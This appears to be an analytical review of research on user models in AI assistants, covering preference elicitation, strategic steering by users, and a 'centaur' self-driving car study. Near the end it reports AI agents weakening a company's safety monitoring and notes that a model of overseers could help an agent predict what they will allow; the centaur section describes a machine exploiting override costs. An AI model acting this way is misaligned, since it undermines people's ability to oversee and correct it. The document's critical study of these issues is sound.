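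This is better evidence than simulated users provide, although nobody in these studies worked with an assistant. The researchers also simulated designers of a car's crash structure and a drainage network, and the system made good recommendations after about ten questions. But this was an easy test, because the same model generated the simulated designers' answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this work. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues assume that people have stable preferences underlying their choices. That assumption is reasonable, but the choices alone can't establish it, and some researchers take reversals like the one with the coffee as evidence that people have no stable preferences.

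### What users believe about the assistant

Users also form ideas about what the assistant is doing. Attributing goals and beliefs to others is called theory of mind, and a user model gives an AI system a form of it. Çelikok and colleagues distinguish four levels of user model according to what each assumes about the user:

| Level | The user, according to the model | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
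| 0 | Has no goal and is only a source of data | Suggest the molecules that score best by its own measure |
| 1 | Has a goal, but doesn't think of the assistant as having one | Suggest molecules that suit the user's goal, though the user may not see why they do |
| 2 | Has a goal and knows that the assistant has one too | Present a molecule so that the user can see how it helps |
| 3 | Also knows that the assistant interprets the user's actions | Allow for responses that the user intends as a way of steering it |

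The simulated users in the 2022 experiments seem to be at level 1, because they judged each suggestion on its merits and never considered why the assistant had made it. Real users often reason further. For example, someone on a video site may avoid clicking "like" on a video they enjoyed because they don't want a week of similar ones.

A level 3 model can represent this behaviour, but it makes the user's goal even harder to infer. A chemist might reject X because it is a bad molecule, or to stop the assistant from suggesting others like it. The model also takes more computation, because the assistant must simulate a user who is simulating the assistant.

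Users can even learn from the assistant's questions. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) studied this in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, using the example of a used-car website that expects some visitors to want cheap cars and others luxurious ones. Visitors who realise that the site's questions are meant to gather information may be able to work out its current assumptions about them and answer accordingly.

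Kaski has recently worked on the same problem with Katt. In *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, a short paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), they object to the common assumption that users report the truth, with perhaps a little random error. In their main experiment, a program searches for the best option by asking a simulated user to score one option at a time. The user gives whatever score will move the program's best guess closest to the right answer, which may mean overrating an option.

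This steering led to better results than honest scores when the user understood the program correctly, but it could make the results worse when the user misunderstood the program's starting assumptions. In another simulation, a recommendation system learned from items that users had chosen to label. It did significantly worse with users who labelled their favourites and the items that just missed being good enough, a strategy that Katt and Kaski consider quite reasonable.

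So users may need to understand an assistant in order to direct it well. Katt and Kaski also propose a way for the program to account for steering, which is to apply Bayes' rule on the assumption that the user is strategic rather than honest. Their experiments only show how steering affects an ordinary program, though, and they leave open how to do the new calculation efficiently. *More Than Irrational*, another paper from the group, presented in January 2026, is about modelling people whose beliefs are biased.

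Other researchers have begun to train assistants to predict what users will say. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant drafts an answer, predicts the user's reply and, if the predicted reply is unfavourable, revises the draft before showing it. Across mathematics, coding and writing tasks, this training helped assistants revise more effectively and reduced how much users had to contribute. The researchers call a study with human users the most important next step. In De Peuter and Kaski's cycle, the user sees the suggestion and can accept it even if the assistant predicted they would reject it. An assistant that revises its drafts in advance may discard one the user would have preferred if its prediction is wrong.

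## Do these assistants leave the person in control?

"Control" can mean that a person's knowledge shapes the result, that the person makes the final choice, or that the person can notice when a system goes wrong and stop it. A person can have one kind of control without another. An expert's answers may improve a model even if the expert has no say in how others use it, and someone who approves every step may still approve a bad one. Kaski and his co-authors have gathered the most evidence about whether people's knowledge shapes the result, and the least about whether people can notice and stop a system that goes wrong.

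### Knowledge that shapes the result

In medicine, Kaski's group has used expert knowledge to make up for small datasets. Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2018), in *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge*, tried to predict the levels of substances such as cholesterol from people's genes. They trained a model on data from 1,000 people and tested it on another 2,918. The model explained 1.8% of the variation in these levels by itself, and 3.2% when it also used experts' answers about which genetic variants mattered and whether they raised or lowered the levels. Kaski included these results in his 2020 keynote.

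That is nearly double, though still very little. There was little room for improvement, since even a much larger study explained only 4–11% in its own data. But the researchers simulated the expert, generating the answers from that larger study's statistics. The result shows that reliable answers help a model with little data, but not whether a human expert could supply them.

In an earlier study from the same project, *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) asked two real experts which genetic features affect how blood-cancer cells respond to 12 drugs. The data covered 3,032 features but only 51 patients. The experts' answers reduced the prediction error by 8%. The researchers had collected the answers beforehand, so the program chose among stored replies instead of questioning the experts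 live.

Even with real experts, the program treats an answer as evidence that might be wrong. In the 2017 model, a feature starts with an average one-in-three chance of being relevant, and the program expects the expert to be right about nine times in ten. If the expert calls a feature relevant, then before the patient data come in its probability rises to

(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3) ≈ 0.82

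The cholesterol model used a starting probability of about 2% that a feature was relevant and a 95% probability that the expert was right. With those numbers, the same calculation gives a feature only a 28% probability of being relevant even after the expert says it is. How much an expert's judgment affects the model therefore depends partly on numbers that its builders choose.

An assistant can save the expert a great deal of work by asking only the questions whose answers should change the predictions most. The cholesterol data allowed 12,428 possible questions, and random questioning found hardly any useful ones in 1,000 attempts. The 2018 method cut the expert's workload to about 11% of what a baseline approach required. But an expert who only answers questions cannot volunteer that, say, one group of samples looks contaminated.

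People don't always accept that role. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) studied 21 people who could see a curve on a screen. A program without access to the curve had to find its highest point. The program picked a position, the participant reported the curve's height there, and the program used the answer to pick the next position. Participants could give a false height. If the program was settling on a minor peak, an exaggerated answer could make it search elsewhere.

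The program scored higher with these participants than when it received the true values (t(599) = 4.1, p < 0.001), and its scores also rose faster (p = 0.031). The average distortion was 19.7 on a scale from 0 (complete honesty) to 100 (the largest distortion the screen allowed). Moderate distortion seemed to work best, though this is based on a graph, not a statistical test. Two participants did worse than the baseline. One hadn't understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what the program would do.

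This is good evidence that people steer, but the participants could already see the highest point. They had no way to tell the program where it was, so they had to mislead it about something else. In that sense, their steering was a way around an interface that gave them too little control. A chemist can't see the best molecule in advance, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

For molecules, there is one small test with a real medicinal chemist, who was also a co-author of the 2022 study by Sundin and colleagues. The study's main experiments used a simulated chemist. In each of three runs, the real chemist rated 100 molecules on how likely they were to act on the dopamine receptor DRD2. The average score of the molecules the software then generated rose from 0.18 to 0.52. In the best run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, while one run didn't improve because its randomly chosen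 starting data were poor. All these scores came from another predictive model, and nobody had made the molecules and tested them.

The chemist found the best run easier to judge because it contained more active molecules, so the person's ability to help depended on what the program showed. The chemist was also answering a factual question about a receptor rather than expressing a goal. The experiment in which the software learned a chemist's goal used only a simulated chemist, whose goal never changed.

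### The final choice

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) is the study that deals most directly with who chooses. It uses "centaur" to mean a person and an AI that act together as one decision-maker. In its example, a person who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to drive to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route goes past a doughnut shop. The person expects to resist the doughnuts, but gives in when the shop is close and regrets it afterwards.

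The researchers model this temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away feels worth

reward / (1 + γ × t)

where γ is the person's impatience. Suppose the vegan meal is worth 10, the doughnut is worth 6 and γ is 2. With the doughnut 10 steps away and the restaurant 13, they feel worth 0.29 and 0.37, so the person prefers the restaurant. With the doughnut 1 step away and the restaurant 4, they feel worth 2.0 and 1.1, and the person takes the wheel.

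At each step the car proposes a move, which the person either allows or overrides. The car can never remove an option. Overriding takes some effort, however, and the model treats that effort as a cost. The simulated person overrides only if

value of the person's own best move − value of the car's move > cost of overriding

The car knows neither the person's impatience nor this cost, and has to infer both from what the person allows. With an impatient person, the outcome depended on the cost:

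| Cost of overriding | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | The person overrode the car whenever they disagreed, and got the doughnut |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The person rejected the shortest route but allowed a detour, two steps longer, that avoided the shop |
| Above 0.4 | The car drove straight past the shop and the person let it |

No real people took part. The simulated person could have refused every move, so formally they always had the final choice. But the car got its proposals accepted by learning which ones weren't worth the person's effort to refuse. It is unclear whether this helps someone's judgment or manages it.

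Çelikok and colleagues, including Kaski as senior author, rely mainly on the person's freedom to refuse. They describe the person as independent and self-interested, and note that the person may ignore the AI completely. They also reject earlier solutions that removed tempting options, calling them unsuitable for AI. In Aalto University's *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, Çelikok said the aim was "to help people make better decisions", not to replace them. He also called irrational behaviour a human weakness that "AI can fix and complement".

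The person in the story asked for help with their diet and is free to refuse it, so the car arguably doesn't coerce them. But that freedom doesn't show that their judgment improves. The simulated person never learns, so on a day without the car they would be just as tempted as before. The researchers also measured success by a standard that gives the present no extra weight, which makes eating the doughnut a mistake by definition. If the person had changed their mind about lunch, the car would be working against what they wanted.

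The paper also describes a case where the machine would have to change the person's mind. A rover collecting good rocks has an accurate sensor that the person believes is bad. The machine could check the rocks from a distance, but the person wouldn't let it pick one up based on the sensor's readings. Repeated measurements would gradually persuade them, though this could take longer than driving to every rock. Çelikok and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically but didn't simulate it.

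Repeated measurements give the person better reasons for a decision, while the detour around the doughnut shop improves the decision without giving them reasons. If designers judge a system only by its results, it may well choose the detour, because informing people takes time. The Aalto Probabilistic Machine Learning Group's *Research of the Probabilistic Machine Learning Group* lists biases among the things a user model should take into account. An assistant could use that knowledge to warn the user about a bias or to plan around it. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that a later version could show the person its predictions. The car might display a message that the person usually stops on this road, then ask which route they want. This would come much closer to strengthening their judgment.

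### Over-reliance and the value of a second opinion

Çelikok and colleagues also use the cost of overriding to describe over-reliance on automation, in which a person acts as if that cost were very high. Someone who relies too little on automation acts as if it were almost zero.

In another of their simulations, the person believed that diagonal moves always failed, when they failed only 10% of the time. The machine inferred the person's beliefs within about 10 of the 100 steps and persuaded them to allow some diagonal moves, and the pair did better than the person alone. The researchers then swapped the beliefs, giving the machine the false one and the person the correct one. The machine learned from the person's overrides to act almost as well as the person.

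This second result depends on the person being willing to object, and here the penalty for overriding was only 0.05. If the penalty were high, the same rule would let the mistaken machine carry on. Reluctance to object therefore makes a good assistant more useful and a bad one more harmful, and people who rarely object will find it hard to tell which they have.

Keeping the final choice with a person can also make the outcome worse. Çelikok and colleagues cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi on legal decisions, in which the machine's advice was more accurate than the decisions people made after seeing it. They also cite work in which suboptimal advice led to better results because people found the best advice too hard to follow. This supports modelling the user, but it also means that a helpful assistant may sometimes withhold the recommendation it rates highest. The person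 would then choose without knowing about the option they might have wanted most.

Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging, though it measures something different. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, and the AI worked alone or with very little human input in 18%. The AI did most of the work in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance.

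An AI model classified the conversations. For each measure, the researchers labelled 10 conversations themselves and revised the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all 10, which is a small check for a quarter of a million conversations. The data also leave out Anthropic's agentic products, where the AI does more by itself. And a person can lead a conversation without judging the answer well.

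People used the answers unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and in 13% of those with the highest stakes. They substantially reworked the answers in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks, 60% of those about consequential ones, and 52% of those with the highest stakes, where they more often asked for explanations instead.

In their results, Shao and colleagues interpret that last change as people scrutinising the output before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that it might weaken oversight "precisely where it matters most". Someone who asks for an explanation may be checking the answer or getting comfortable with accepting it, and the data don't show whether the answers were right.

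Like Kaski, they call for better user models, but they want these to also capture how people learn and which kinds of help make them more capable. In *Balance Human Agency & AI Assistance*, Khoo, Ryan and colleagues warn that AI assistance can "subtly erode human agency" and that existing principles are too general to guide designers. One practical test would be to take the assistant away after a few months and see whether people choose better or worse than before they had it. The studies by Kaski's group described here measure performance only while the assistant is helping.

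### Noticing and stopping a system that goes wrong

To stop a system, people must be able to see what it is doing and recognise that something is wrong. They also need a way to stop it that the system can't get around.

In the steering experiment, participants normally saw a display of the program's current estimate of the curve and how uncertain it was. In a small pilot without this display, Colella and colleagues found that people were much less able to steer the program. They concluded that such systems need to be transparent and learnable. That was fairly easy to arrange for one curve on a screen, but it would be much harder for a program searching millions of possible molecules.

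In the centaur study, the person sees every move before it happens and an override always works, so the only difficulty is recognising a bad move. The simulated person is poor at this in one respect, because they judge each move as if the machine will agree with them from the next step onwards. Suppose that overriding carries a penalty of 0.3 and every move the machine proposes is 0.25 worse than the person's own choice. The person never objects, and after 20 moves has lost 5. The researchers didn't test a machine that exploited this, but the loss follows from their override rule. The detour around the doughnut shop works in much the same way, except that the person ends up better off.

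A real person might notice the pattern and start objecting. Çelikok and colleagues suggest modelling people who learn about the machine as they go. They also let designers decide how the machine should value overrides. Designers could penalise a car for each override, so that it avoids forcing the driver to take over, or reward an aircraft's autopilot for safely prompting one when the pilot's attention drifts. The autopilot reward is the closest the study comes to designing for oversight, but it wasn't part of the experiments.

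All of this assumes that the machine is trying to help and cannot disable the override. The person and the machine may disagree about the odds or about how much to value the future, but both work from approximate versions of the same task. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents that act on real computer systems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

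A better user model wouldn't solve that problem, and could make it worse if an agent used its model of the people overseeing it to predict which actions they would allow. Overseers of such agents need monitoring and access limits that work even when the agents don't cooperate.

The rule that an assistant may only make suggestions is the simplest part of Kaski's approach, and the part that helps most here. An assistant without the power to act can't switch off a monitor, however good or bad its user model is. It could still give misleading advice, though the assistant in De Peuter and Kaski's simulations never tried to mislead.
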